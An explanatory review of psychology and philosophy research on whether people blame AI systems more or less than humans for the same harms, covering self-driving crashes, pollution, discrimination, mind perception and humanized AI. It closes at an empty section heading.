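# Why people blame AI more than humans for the same transgressions, and when they do not

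## What blame is and how it is compared between people and AI

Blame is the judgment that an agent is at fault for a harm or for breaking a norm. Psychologists have long studied how people blame one another, and over roughly the past decade they have also studied how people blame artificial intelligence (AI). They usually describe the same misdeed to different groups of people and change only whether a human or a machine commits it. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) report in their review, *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a person does. Explaining this pattern depends on what blame is and how researchers measure it.

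### One case, told twice

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people in the United States a short story to read. Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields, uses a new fertilizer to increase the yield, knowing that it pollutes the groundwater. The season is very dry, so no rain dilutes the fertilizer, and many people in the area suffer serious health problems. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a robot "equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions", or a subcontracting company. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether heavy rain prevented the harm.

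The story raises four questions that people tend to confuse in everyday talk. The first is whether the act was wrong, and here participants' average ratings hardly differed between the employee and the robot. The second is who or what caused the harm. Jarvis did, but so did the dry weather and, in a looser sense, whoever put Jarvis in charge of the fields. The third is who is to blame, which is different from causation because nobody blames the weather. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee, though the overall effect of the type of agent was small. The fourth is who must pay. Only a legal person can be liable, meaning legally required to compensate for harm, so a robot cannot be liable however much the public blames it. The law also applies its own tests of fault.

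Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, explain that judgments of wrongness and blame can diverge because wrongness applies to an action and blame to an agent. Blame also needs what they call warrant. People accept "it's just wrong" from someone who cannot say why, but they expect anyone who blames a person to justify it with facts about that person, such as what she knew, intended and could have done differently.

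### The path model

Their theory centers on the path model of blame, which sets out the order in which an observer looks for those facts. The observer first notices an event that violates a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it. If none did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has no one to blame. The agent must also be eligible for blame, unlike an infant. An agent is eligible if the norm applies to it and it can understand norms, remember them and change its behavior accordingly.

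The observer next judges whether the agent brought the event about intentionally. If so, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Self-defense can reduce blame to very little, while a selfish or vengeful motive increases it. If the event was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so, which includes both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it. An agent who lacked either the obligation or the capacity is not blamed.

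Malle and his co-authors tested this order by describing bad events and letting people ask whatever they wanted to know. People asked mainly about causes at first, then about intention once they knew an agent was involved, and then about reasons once they knew the act was intentional. In other experiments, participants read sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident. They revised their blame more slowly when new information indicated that the act was intentional than when it added detail about an accident.

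Other psychologists doubt that the process runs in only one direction. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the theory, argues that judgments of blame and cause may feed into each other repeatedly. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, had earlier proposed that observers react to a harmful event spontaneously and then review the evidence in a way that favors blame. If Alicke is right, someone who already dislikes self-driving cars may want to blame the car and therefore conclude that it could have braked. The reasons they give would then be a poor guide to why they blame it.

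### Where the two versions can come apart

Polluting groundwater with fertilizer violates the same norm whether the employee or the robot spread it. Judgments of the two can first differ when the observer considers eligibility, because some people decide that norms don't apply to machines and look for a human to blame instead. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked participants to judge a military decision by a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI. In their first experiment, 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone denied that the machine could be a moral agent, with comments such as "it's a machine".

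The robot and the employee differ less obviously in intention. In both versions, Jarvis uses the fertilizer deliberately, and the pollution is a known side effect. Participants in this experiment attributed about as much knowledge and desire to the robot as to the employee, though an observer who perceives little mind in a robot might hesitate to say that it knows or wants anything.

*AI in the Sky* suggests that people blame a pilot and a machine differently because they consider different reasons for each one's choice. In its scenario, a pilot, drone or AI must either launch or cancel a missile strike on terrorists who are planning a suicide bombing. Military commanders have approved the strike, but a child has entered the blast zone. Participants thought launching was about equally obligatory for all three, but they blamed the pilot more than the machines for canceling and less for launching.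 The researchers propose that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, so that orders justify launching and make canceling harder to excuse, and that they do not extend this reasoning to a machine. A follow-up experiment offered some support. When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, the pilot's extra blame for canceling fell from over 20 points to 8.5 on a 100-point scale, although the change narrowly missed statistical significance.

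If Jarvis does not know about the pollution, the observer considers obligation and capacity. An employee's obligation comes with the job, but a robot's is less clear, and an observer might assign it to Shill & Co. instead. Beliefs about capacity could raise or lower the blame a machine receives, since one person may assume that an AI has access to everything ever written about fertilizer and another that it can notice nothing outside its programming. Evidence from driving suggests that people consider difficulty when they blame either kind of agent. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that both human and machine drivers received more blame for mistakes in simple situations than in novel or complex ones, though the machines received more blame across situations.

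In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024), 2,647 participants read a deliberately vague account of a crash at a busy intersection, in which either a taxi driver or a self-driving car hit another car and injured its driver. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more (64.0) than the taxi driver (59.8). They then learned whether the agent wanted the crash, intended it, could have foreseen it, was a capable driver and tried to prevent it. After that, average blame for the two no longer differed detectably. The initial gap therefore seems to come partly from what people assumed about the car when the story left these details out.

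### How researchers build the comparison

All these experiments are matched comparisons, in which the act and the outcome are the same and only the agent differs. Researchers still have several design choices to make, and some of them can change the result.

Stuart and Kneer used a between-subjects design, in which each participant reads about only one agent. Participants cannot see that the study compares humans with machines, so they have no reason to adjust their answers to look consistent. But they may use the scale differently for different agents, so a 5 out of 7 for a robot could mean "a lot, for a robot". In a within-subjects design, each participant judges both agents, which gives the two ratings a common reference point but makes the contrast obvious. Some participants may then even out their ratings to be fair, and others may exaggerate a difference because they think the researchers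 expect one.

The response format matters at least as much. Stojilović and colleagues had participants rate each party's blame separately, so the ratings could add up to any total. In the self-driving version, the average ratings were about 73 for the car, 68.4 for the taxi company, 65.7 for the manufacturer, 70.9 for the programmer and 26.3 for the injured driver, which total roughly 300. In the version with a human taxi driver, they were about 73 for the taxi driver, 34.8 for the company, 21.1 for the driving instructor and 20.9 for the injured driver, which total about 150. The car and the taxi driver therefore received about the same rating, but as a share of all the blame assigned, the car has about a quarter and the taxi driver about half. People asked to divide up 100% themselves might not choose exactly these proportions. Even so, a study that uses shares could find that people blame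 the AI less, while a study that uses separate ratings could find no difference, even if their participants agreed.

It also matters which parties a study compares. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that people blamed the driver of an ordinary car more than the user of an autonomous one. Both are human, so the result does not show whether people blame the autonomous car itself more or less than a driver.

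Researchers also choose whether one agent or both make the mistake. In a sole failure, one agent causes the harm and no other agent is at fault, while in a joint failure a human and an AI both contribute. A team including Edmond Awad of the University of Exeter presented both kinds to 5,000 respondents, using fatal accidents in cars with a human and a machine driver. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, when the secondary driver wrongly took control and steered off course, respondents clearly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude from several driving studies that people blame the machine more when each fails alone but the human more when they fail together, so findings about one kind of failure do not apply to the other.

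The wording of the question and the choice of which participants to include can also affect a study's results. Some researchers ask about "responsibility" instead of blame. Malle and colleagues reject the word "responsibility" as "hopelessly equivocal" because studies have used it for causation, obligation and blame itself. *AI in the Sky* excludes participants who denied that the machine was a moral agent. Most of them had assigned it little or no blame, so excluding them raises the average blame assigned to machines.

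### Whether a machine can deserve blame

Philosophers have mostly regarded blaming machines as a mistake. On many accounts, to blame someone is to resent them or to judge that they showed ill will, and one purpose of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. Alrawashdeh (2023) writes in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* that resentment can be appropriate toward a person who punches her but not toward a cat that bites her, because only the person is a moral agent, one who can grasp moral reasons. A traveler can "blame" a traffic jam for a delay, but only in the sense that the jam caused it.

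Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that even if a machine cannot deserve blame, a human does not always deserve it instead. His premise is that people are justly responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual. An operator who uses the machine as specified is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. A machine that keeps learning in use breaks this arrangement, because its behavior comes to depend on experience that neither of them supplied or could predict. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents chose the gallop, and he suggests that perhaps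 nobody can justly be blamed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow later extended the argument to autonomous weapons.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, rejects the premise about control. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist has no control at that moment. But the driver knew of the risk, could weigh it, and chose to drive, which is enough to make the driver responsible. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible if it kills civilians, because the commander knew that such weapons can do so, even if no one could predict when. This reply is persuasive when the type of accident is foreseeable, as it arguably is when a robot pet collides with a child. It would also direct attention to Shill & Co. for leaving its fields to a robot. The reply is weaker when no one could have foreseen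 even the type of harm, and the chapter concedes that a gap may remain in those cases.

These arguments concern whether people *should* blame AI, while the experiments concern whether they *do*, and neither can settle the other question. Many participants do appear to mean it literally when they say that a robot knows something. Stuart and Kneer let theirs say that the robot only "knew", in quotation marks, about the pollution, but they were unwilling to choose this metaphorical description. This finding about how people think does not make the robot a fit target for blame. It does support a practical worry, which Stuart and Kneer share, that blaming a machine may let its owners, users or designers escape blame. One of their results hints that the public may sense this danger. Participants who read that the robot knew of the risk blamed it less when people fell ill than when rain prevented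 any harm, the reverse of the usual pattern for humans. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people hold back to avoid excusing the humans responsible, but this remains a conjecture because the questions about blame concerned only the robot.

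## When AI is blamed more than a person, and when it is blamed the same or less

In experiments about car crashes, people usually blame a self-driving car more than a human driver who makes the same mistake. In several other settings, they blame a machine about as much as a person, or less. The size of the gap varies greatly, and some of the experiments measure outrage, responsibility or punishment instead of blame.

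Psychologists often express the size of a gap as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If participants blame the AI more and d is 0.2, a random participant who read about the AI will have assigned more blame than a random participant who read about the human about 56% of the time. With a d of 0.8, the figure rises to about 71%.

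### Crashes with one driver

In 2020, Hong, Wang and Lanz asked 284 people to read about an accident and rate how responsible the driver was. Across eight versions of the story, the driver was human or AI and male or female, and the victim survived or died. Participants blamed the AI driver more than the human one. They also blamed drivers more when the victim died, but the driver's gender made no significant difference.

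Franklin and colleagues tested whether the gap in blame between human and machine drivers depends on how hard the driving is. In their first study, 198 participants each read six short stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash, and rated how much the driver was to blame. Each participant read about only human or only machine drivers, in only simple or only complex situations. A second study, in which 317 participants each read five stories, added situations that drivers rarely meet, such as having to cross the center line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle.

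Participants blamed the machine driver more in both studies. Franklin and colleagues do not report d for these gaps, but converting their test statistics, which differ slightly between the text and the figure captions, gives values between about 0.25 and 0.35. In the second study, the gap was clear in novel and complex situations and inconclusive in simple ones. The situation affected blame much more than the type of driver did. Average blame per story was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

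Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in blame between human and machine may seem small. They argue that it could grow in public debate, because journalists may also tend to blame the machine more and because people often adopt the majority view around them. This is plausible, but they did not test it, since their participants judged the crashes on their own.

Liu and Du (2022) found a similar gap in China. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, reanalyzed one of their experiments, in which 325 people read a simulated news report about a fatal crash. A human driver and an automated driving system shared control of the semi-automated car, and one of them caused the crash. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants' blame ratings averaged 7.42 for the human driver and 7.92 for the machine (d = 0.27). The gap was slightly larger when they rated who had caused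 the death (d = 0.36).

This experiment is weaker evidence about AI itself because of how its questions were worded. Participants who read that the human caused the crash rated "the driver", but those who read that the machine caused it rated "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together. Someone who thought that software cannot deserve blame, but that the company had tested it badly, could still have answered 10. Summaries can easily leave out this detail. A press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, mentions the manufacturer in its text but not in its title.

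Chu and colleagues asked 259 people in China the same questions about a new crash. Either a driver working for a supermarket chain or a fully automated vehicle doing the same job swerves to avoid a car that suddenly changes lanes, goes out of control, and kills a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Average blame was 5.24 for the human and 6.73 for the machine and its manufacturer (d = 0.59). The other car's lane change set off the crash, so this is not strictly a sole failure.

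Participants seem to have made more allowance for bad luck when the driver was human. Average blame in the supermarket experiment was about 2.2 points lower than in Liu and Du's for the human driver, but only 1.2 points lower for the machine. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two experiments used different people and different crashes. The supermarket experiment also complicates Liu and Du's explanation that people blame the machine more partly because its crash upsets them more. Liu and Du's participants reported stronger negative feelings about the machine's crash. In the supermarket experiment, the two versions upset people equally, yet the gap in blame was larger than in Liu and Du's.

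Franklin and colleagues asked only about the driver and still found a gap, so the mention of manufacturers cannot explain the whole pattern. It may explain part of the gap in the two Chinese experiments.

All of these experiments, and the one by Stojilović and colleagues, found a difference in the same direction. Bonnefon and colleagues add that people judge a comparable crash to be more severe and less acceptable when a self-driving car causes it. However, the studies are not fully independent, because Matija Franklin worked on two of them, Peng Liu worked on another two, and all of them used written accounts of crashes. Chu and colleagues call the gap a bias but leave open whether it is a mistake, since people may have good reason to be skeptical of a new technology or to press its makers to improve it.

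### Language models judging the same crashes

Chu and colleagues also presented crashes to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models available through ChatGPT in 2023. Language models are trained on human writing, so they may pick up human attitudes. Some researchers use them as stand-ins for human participants, which works only if the models' answers match people's judgments.

The researchers treated each new chat as a separate participant and ran about 90 chats for each version of Liu and Du's crash. GPT-4 assigned more blame to the machine and its manufacturer (9.01) than to the human driver (8.30), while GPT-3.5's ratings did not differ significantly. In the supermarket crash, which was probably not in either model's training data, both models blamed the machine more than the human, with GPT-4 averaging 6.72 for the machine and 3.80 for the human.

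In the supermarket crash, the effect size (d) was 3.05 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for people. These figures exaggerate the contrast because repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from many different people, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation produces a larger d. On the ten-point scale, GPT-4's gap was 2.9 points, about twice the human gap of 1.5.

The models resembled people less closely in another study, which used four accident scenarios from Hidalgo and colleagues in which a falling tree, or a pedestrian or dog running into the road, leads to a crash. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as slightly more harmful and less morally right than the human driver's, as did Hidalgo and colleagues' American participants. Those participants also judged the car's action more intentional and the car more responsible, whereas GPT-4 judged the action less intentional and, in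 the two scenarios with a falling tree, held the car less responsible. Chu and colleagues suggest that the wording contributed to this, since the question here was about the car alone. The models often explained that its developers and operators should share the responsibility.

The supermarket crash makes it unlikely that the models were repeating published answers. They could still have picked up a general suspicion of driverless cars from news stories and online discussion. Chu and colleagues think it more likely that models and people reach similar verdicts in different ways, partly because a language model presumably has no feelings that could drive its judgment. They also warn that language models' behavior can change fairly quickly. Both models are now several generations old, and current ones may answer differently.

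### Insults, favoritism and disobedience

*Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) covered a much wider range of misdeeds and found the opposite result. Maninger and Shank took 18 one-sentence scenarios that other psychologists had written to illustrate six kinds of moral violation: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. They adapted each scenario so that a machine was the wrongdoer, then rewrote the adapted version with a human as the wrongdoer.

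In one scenario, a weight-loss kiosk, or the worker at the kiosk, tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans. In others, a robot mascot boos its own school's team, a smart home system turns up the television while its user talks about his military service, and a morgue robot leaves its spare battery on a dead body to charge.

In the main experiment, each of 281 people read about either human or machine wrongdoers, with one scenario for each kind of violation. On a five-point scale, average blame was 3.88 for humans and 2.34 for machines. Treating all 1,591 ratings as independent gives a d of about 1.1, far larger than the gaps in the crash studies. Participants considered the acts almost equally wrong, averaging 3.56 for humans and 3.41 for machines. As with the fertilizer, they condemned the act without blaming the machine as much.

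Stuart and Kneer describe an earlier experiment by Shank, DeSanti and Maninger with a similar result. It used four scenarios based on real events, such as a Twitter bot posting hate speech. People typically considered the AI less at fault than a human, but still assigned it some fault.

Maninger and Shank also found that participants believed the machines were less able than the humans to change the outcome (2.01 against 3.60 on a four-point scale). Participants described 44% of the machines' acts as intentional, against 82% of the humans' acts. The researchers then used regression to estimate how blame would differ if participants had seen humans and machines as alike in ability, intention, reasons and responsibility, and had considered their acts equally wrong.

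Most of the gap disappeared. People still blamed machines slightly less than humans overall, and less for betrayal, but they blamed machines more for unfairness. For the other four kinds of violation, including harm, no significant difference remained.

Maninger and Shank conclude from their harm result that people blame a machine that directly hurts someone about as much as they would a human. This holds only for the adjusted comparison, since participants' actual ratings were lower for machines. The harm scenarios were also mild, with two about insulting a woman's appearance and one about jabbing a dog to make it do tricks, so they are a poor guide to blame for fatal accidents.

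The adjustment is questionable because participants rated blame before they answered questions about ability and intention. Some may have chosen answers that fit the blame they had already assigned. Alicke's theory that people review evidence in a way that favors blame would predict this.

The human and machine versions also did not always match. In one pair, a robot referee is "making bad calls" that help its favored team, while a human referee is "intentionally making bad calls". The extra word probably increased blame for the human. In other pairs, the wording matched but participants interpreted the act differently. When someone turned their back on a boss, or turned up the television while a boss was talking, 56% of participants classified the act as subverting authority. When a machine did the same to its user, 21% classified it that way, and 39% saw nothing morally wrong. People may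 not see the machine's act as rebellion because they do not think of a machine as having a place in a hierarchy.

These problems could explain some of a gap this large, but probably not all of it, because machines received less blame across all six kinds of violation. It is harder to tell why the crash studies found the opposite. A car crash is an accident that can kill, while most of these scenarios describe small offenses that a human would commit on purpose. The machines differ too, from kiosks to robots. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference reverses the result.

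### Pollution and lying

Stuart and Kneer's fertilizer experiment provides a little evidence about serious harm outside driving. They call blame "relatively similar" across the employee, the robot and the company, although participants blamed the robot less than the other two whenever people fell ill.

The two descriptions are compatible because the effect was small. After setting aside the effects of the other factors, the type of agent accounted for about 4% of the variation in blame, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution accounted for about 22%. The experiment is therefore evidence that people blame a machine for harming people somewhat less than they would blame a person, although it used only one story.

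Participants blamed the company almost exactly as much as the employee, so a general reluctance to blame anything other than an individual human does not explain why they blamed the robot less. Severity alone cannot explain the contrast with car crashes, since many people in the story suffer serious health problems. But the fertilizer story differs from a crash in that Jarvis spreads the fertilizer deliberately and another company owns the fields.

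Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment on lying in which Kneer found that people blamed a robot and a human to similar degrees, and were about as willing to say that the robot had lied as that the human had.

### Discrimination

Bonnefon and colleagues report that people feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a human does, relying mainly on experiments that Bigman and colleagues published in 2023. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that people suspect a human, but not a machine, of discriminating on purpose, and that this suspicion makes them angry.

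People also felt less moral outrage when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a person did, according to *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026). Their outrage fell further when they read an explanation of how the algorithm had learned its bias from historical data. More transparency may therefore not lead to more accountability. The explanation may be accurate and help engineers correct the algorithm, but it also seems to reduce public pressure on the lender to do so.

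People can blame a bank's algorithm without feeling outraged at it. In an experiment by Hong and Williams, which Stuart and Kneer summarize, an AI or a human calculated how likely a prisoner was to reoffend and then decided whether to grant parole. When the decision rested on racist assumptions, participants held the AI and the human equally responsible and equally to blame. In Maninger and Shank's scenarios about unfairness, which involved bribery and favoritism instead of racial bias, participants blamed machines less than people. The adjusted figures suggest that this leniency depended on seeing the machine as less able and less deliberate than a person.

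The evidence on discrimination shows that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, but it is much less clear that they consider the algorithm less at fault.

### Dealing with a machine directly

Participants in almost all of these experiments judge a machine after reading about a stranger's accident or loan. Other researchers have studied people who deal with a machine themselves or imagine doing so.

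*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. It included only studies in which a human and an artificial partner, such as a chatbot, virtual character or robot, performed a task equally well. In the 12 studies that measured responsibility, participants attributed less of it to the artificial partner than to the human. The average gap was 0.51 in Hedges' g, a unit nearly the same as d. The 95% confidence interval, which indicates how precise the estimate is, runs from 0.30 to 0.72.

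This does not contradict the crash studies, for two reasons. Zhou and colleagues define responsibility to include credit as well as blame. A customer might give a chatbot less credit than a human clerk for finding a cheap flight, but blame both equally for booking the wrong date. The average of these answers would show less responsibility for the chatbot, even though the customer blames it just as much. Zhou and colleagues also excluded studies in which participants were only observers, and someone who reads a news report about a crash is an observer.

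The average also combines very different results. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 82% of the variation among the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. One possible source of these differences is whether participants had a live interaction or only imagined one. The gap was −0.63 in the nine studies with imagined interactions and −0.19 in the three with live ones. The confidence interval for the live studies ran from −0.59 to 0.21, which is compatible with a clear reduction in responsibility, no difference, or a small increase.

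The nine studies with imagined interactions all took place online and the three live ones in laboratories, so the setting could explain the difference in results, rather than whether the interaction was live. The difference is still a reason for caution about the rest of the evidence, because the crash and pollution experiments also rely on imagined events, and people who actually deal with a machine may judge it differently.

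Experiments with real money suggest that people can be as hard on machines as on humans. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports that more than 6,000 participants could give up their own money to punish unfair treatment. They retaliated against unfair machines as often as against unfair humans, even though an algorithm cannot feel the loss of money. Giving up money is stronger evidence of a real reaction than a rating on a scale.

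It is less clear why people paid to punish the algorithm. They may have blamed it, but they may also have wanted to relieve their anger, signal that the treatment was unacceptable or hurt the algorithm's owner. They may also have punished algorithms and humans equally often without feeling equally angry. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people are always lenient with machines that treat people unfairly. It may differ from the loan study's result because people who retaliate are responding to their own treatment, not a stranger's.

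### The pattern by setting

Bonnefon and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results on driving apply to other domains. The evidence from pollution and everyday misdeeds suggests that they often do not. Even in driving, Awad and colleagues found that the result changes when a human and a machine share control and both contribute to a crash. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame*, have since studied humans and machines that act independently of each other. The table below lists the main findings by setting.

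| Setting | AI compared with a person | Size of the gap | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with one driver, human or AI | More blame | Small to medium (d of about 0.25 to 0.6) | Fairly strong. Hong and colleagues, Franklin and colleagues, Liu and Du, and Chu and colleagues all found it, but only with written accounts of crashes. |
| Crash to which a human and an AI both contribute | Less blame | No single figure | Fairly strong for cars. Bonnefon and colleagues cite several experiments. |
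| Insults, favoritism, disloyalty and similar acts | Less blame | Large (d of about 1.1) | Moderate. Maninger and Shank used 18 scenarios, but some pairs did not match closely. |
| Pollution that makes people ill | Less blame | Small | Limited. Stuart and Kneer tested one story. |
| Lying | About the same blame | None found | Limited. It comes from one study by Kneer. |
| Discrimination | Less outrage, but equal blame in a parole experiment | No single figure | Moderate for outrage and weak for blame. |
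| Imagined interaction with a partner | Less responsibility | Medium (g = −0.63) | Moderate. Zhou and colleagues combined nine studies, which mix credit with blame. |
| Live interaction with a partner | Possibly less responsibility | Small and uncertain (g = −0.19) | Weak. Only three studies measured it. |
| Unfair treatment that people can pay to punish | Equally frequent punishment | None found | Large sample, but people may punish for reasons other than blame. |

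## How perceived agency and feeling change blame

One explanation for this mixed pattern is that blame depends on how much of a mind people see in the wrongdoer. Psychologists call this mind perception, which means attributing mental capacities to something, whether or not it has them. Someone who thinks a robot can plan and decide may blame it more than someone who thinks it only follows instructions. Experiments that compare one AI with another mostly support this idea. Comparisons between AI and humans are harder to explain this way, because people see far less mind in AI yet blame self-driving cars more than human drivers.

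### The Mind Survey

This research builds on *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which surveyed people online about 13 characters. The characters included a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, three animals and God. The only machine was Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling sounds.

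Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain. Respondents compared the characters in pairs and indicated on a five-point scale which one had more of that capacity. Six other surveys asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. About 2,000 people completed 2,399 surveys.

The researchers then used factor analysis to find ratings that rise and fall together. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation. One, which they called "experience", is the perceived capacity to feel hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and similar states. The other, "agency", is the perceived capacity to plan, decide, control oneself, remember, communicate and tell right from wrong. Adults scored high on both, while God scored high on agency and low on experience. According to a summary by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) in *Robots, Chatbots,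 Self-Driving Cars*, Kismet had moderate agency, between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old, and about as much experience as the dead woman.

Agency and experience correlated with different moral judgments. In one survey, people judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated more with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). In another, people judged which character it would be more painful to harm, and their answers correlated more with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). The usual explanation is that a character who can plan and exercise self-control could have acted differently and so can be responsible for what happened, while one who can feel can suffer and so needs protection.

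These correlations rest on only 13 characters, ranging from a fetus to God. They help explain why people would punish an adult more than a baby, but they are a weaker guide to smaller differences, such as those between two kinds of robot. The question was also about punishment, and people can blame someone without punishing them. The dimensions also overlap, as Gray and colleagues report that the capacity for thought, which they count as agency, was almost as closely related to experience. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that it was premature to conclude that people divide mental life into these two parts.

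### Ratings of 14 AI systems

Ladak and colleagues updated the survey with 14 AI systems, including ChatGPT, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, a robot puppy called Jennie, and Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. They added 12 other entities for comparison, from a rock to an adult human. Each of 975 people in the United States rated about half of the entities on scales from 0 to 100.

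Participants saw far less mind in every AI than in a person. Average agency ratings ranged from 22 for Jennie to 39 for Cicero, compared with 94 for an adult human. Average experience ratings ranged from 5 for the Roomba to 17 for Jennie, compared with 97 for an adult. ChatGPT's experience rating was not detectably different from a rock's.

The survey also measured moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. Participants rated how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a negative outcome. AI systems scored higher on moral agency than on mental agency, and their scores varied more. The Tesla scored highest among them at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee, and the Roomba scored lowest at 23. An adult human scored 94.

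People held an AI more responsible when they saw more mind in it. Agency and experience contributed about equally, although Gray and colleagues' results suggest that agency should matter much more. Perceived mind also does not fully determine how much moral agency people see in an AI. Cicero, a program that plays a board game, had the highest rating for mental agency but a fairly low one for moral agency, perhaps because it cannot kill someone as a car can.

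### Making an AI seem more human

These ratings cannot show that seeing a mind in a machine causes people to blame it, since people who already hold a machine responsible may describe it in more human terms. Researchers have tested for causation by varying how they describe a machine and measuring whether blame changes.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies, the first of which was correlational. Each of 180 people read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labels a user's African American friends as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI seemed to have and divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received about 8% on average. For each additional point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, the AI's share was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's was 3.0 points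 lower.

In the next study, Joo tested whether making an AI seem human changed how people blamed it. The AI decided the order of COVID-19 vaccinations at a university. Some participants read that it was called Tay, was tall and 30 years old, liked coffee, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Others read about an unnamed program. This time, the 163 participants rated each party's fault separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The human description raised average blame for the AI from 2.36 to 3.03. It did not reduce blame for anyone else, and average blame for the company and the programmers was slightly but not significantly higher.

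The last study used a story in which an AI shows violent videos to a three-year-old. The story described what the programmer, the company and its AI management team had each done, so participants no longer read only about the AI. Some of the 101 participants read that the AI was Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar, has situational awareness and can make intentional decisions. Participants again divided 100% of the responsibility. Tony received 10.2% and the unnamed AI 5.8%. The company received 23.2% when the AI was Tony and 29.5% when it was unnamed.

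Joo's main finding, that a more human-like AI receives more blame, appeared in all three studies. The finding that the company benefits is much weaker:

- It appeared only when the shares had to add up to 100%. If the AI's share rises under that rule, someone else's must fall.
- In the Tony study, the difference for the company was barely significant (p = 0.045) on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction only. A standard two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The same is true of the increase in blame for Tony, but that result has the vaccination study to support it.
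- Joo did not predict which party would benefit, and checking several parties makes a chance result more likely.

Joo also advises caution because the result depended on how the studies measured blame. The shift is at most small, since even Tony received less than half as much blame as the company.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, changed much less about the machine. They described workplace and other accidents and called the machine either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one story, a fabrication robot, or a fabrication machine, is moving a metal rod along the production line when the rod impales the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. Each of 145 participants read eight of the 24 stories, four with each label.

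Participants attributed more agency to the robots than to the machines and blamed them more. Both differences were about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and a repeat with 143 new participants produced nearly the same result. Perceived agency statistically accounted for about half of the label's effect on blame. The repeat also measured how much participants thought the robots and machines could feel. These ratings were close to zero for both and did not help to explain the difference in blame. Feeling might still affect blame when people believe a machine can feel, but these experiments could not detect that.

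These figures warrant caution because the blame score included a question about whether the machine caused the accident, which mixed causation with blame. Dawtry and Callan also did not test whether blaming a robot leads people to see more agency in it.

Their last experiment addressed both problems. It dropped the question about causation and varied the robot's abilities directly. In the story, a military robot fires its machine gun during a raid and kills a girl. For half of the 282 participants, the robot had better sensors, recognition and navigation and needed less human oversight. These participants blamed the robot more (3.53) than the others blamed the less sophisticated one (2.95).

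Blame for the humans did not fall in either experiment that measured it. Managers received as much blame when the accident involved a robot as when it involved a machine, and the officer and operator in the military story received about 5 out of 7 whichever robot they used. This agrees with Joo's result for separate ratings and gives further reason to doubt that a human-like AI reduces the blame people receive.

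Calling a machine a robot can also lead people to judge its failures more kindly. *Call it robot* reports that customers did so when the researchers called a self-service technology a robot instead of an automatic machine, and that higher perceived agency explained the difference. However, those customers were evaluating a service, and someone can be understanding about a hotel robot's mistake while still attributing it to the robot.

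### Agency and feeling are hard to separate

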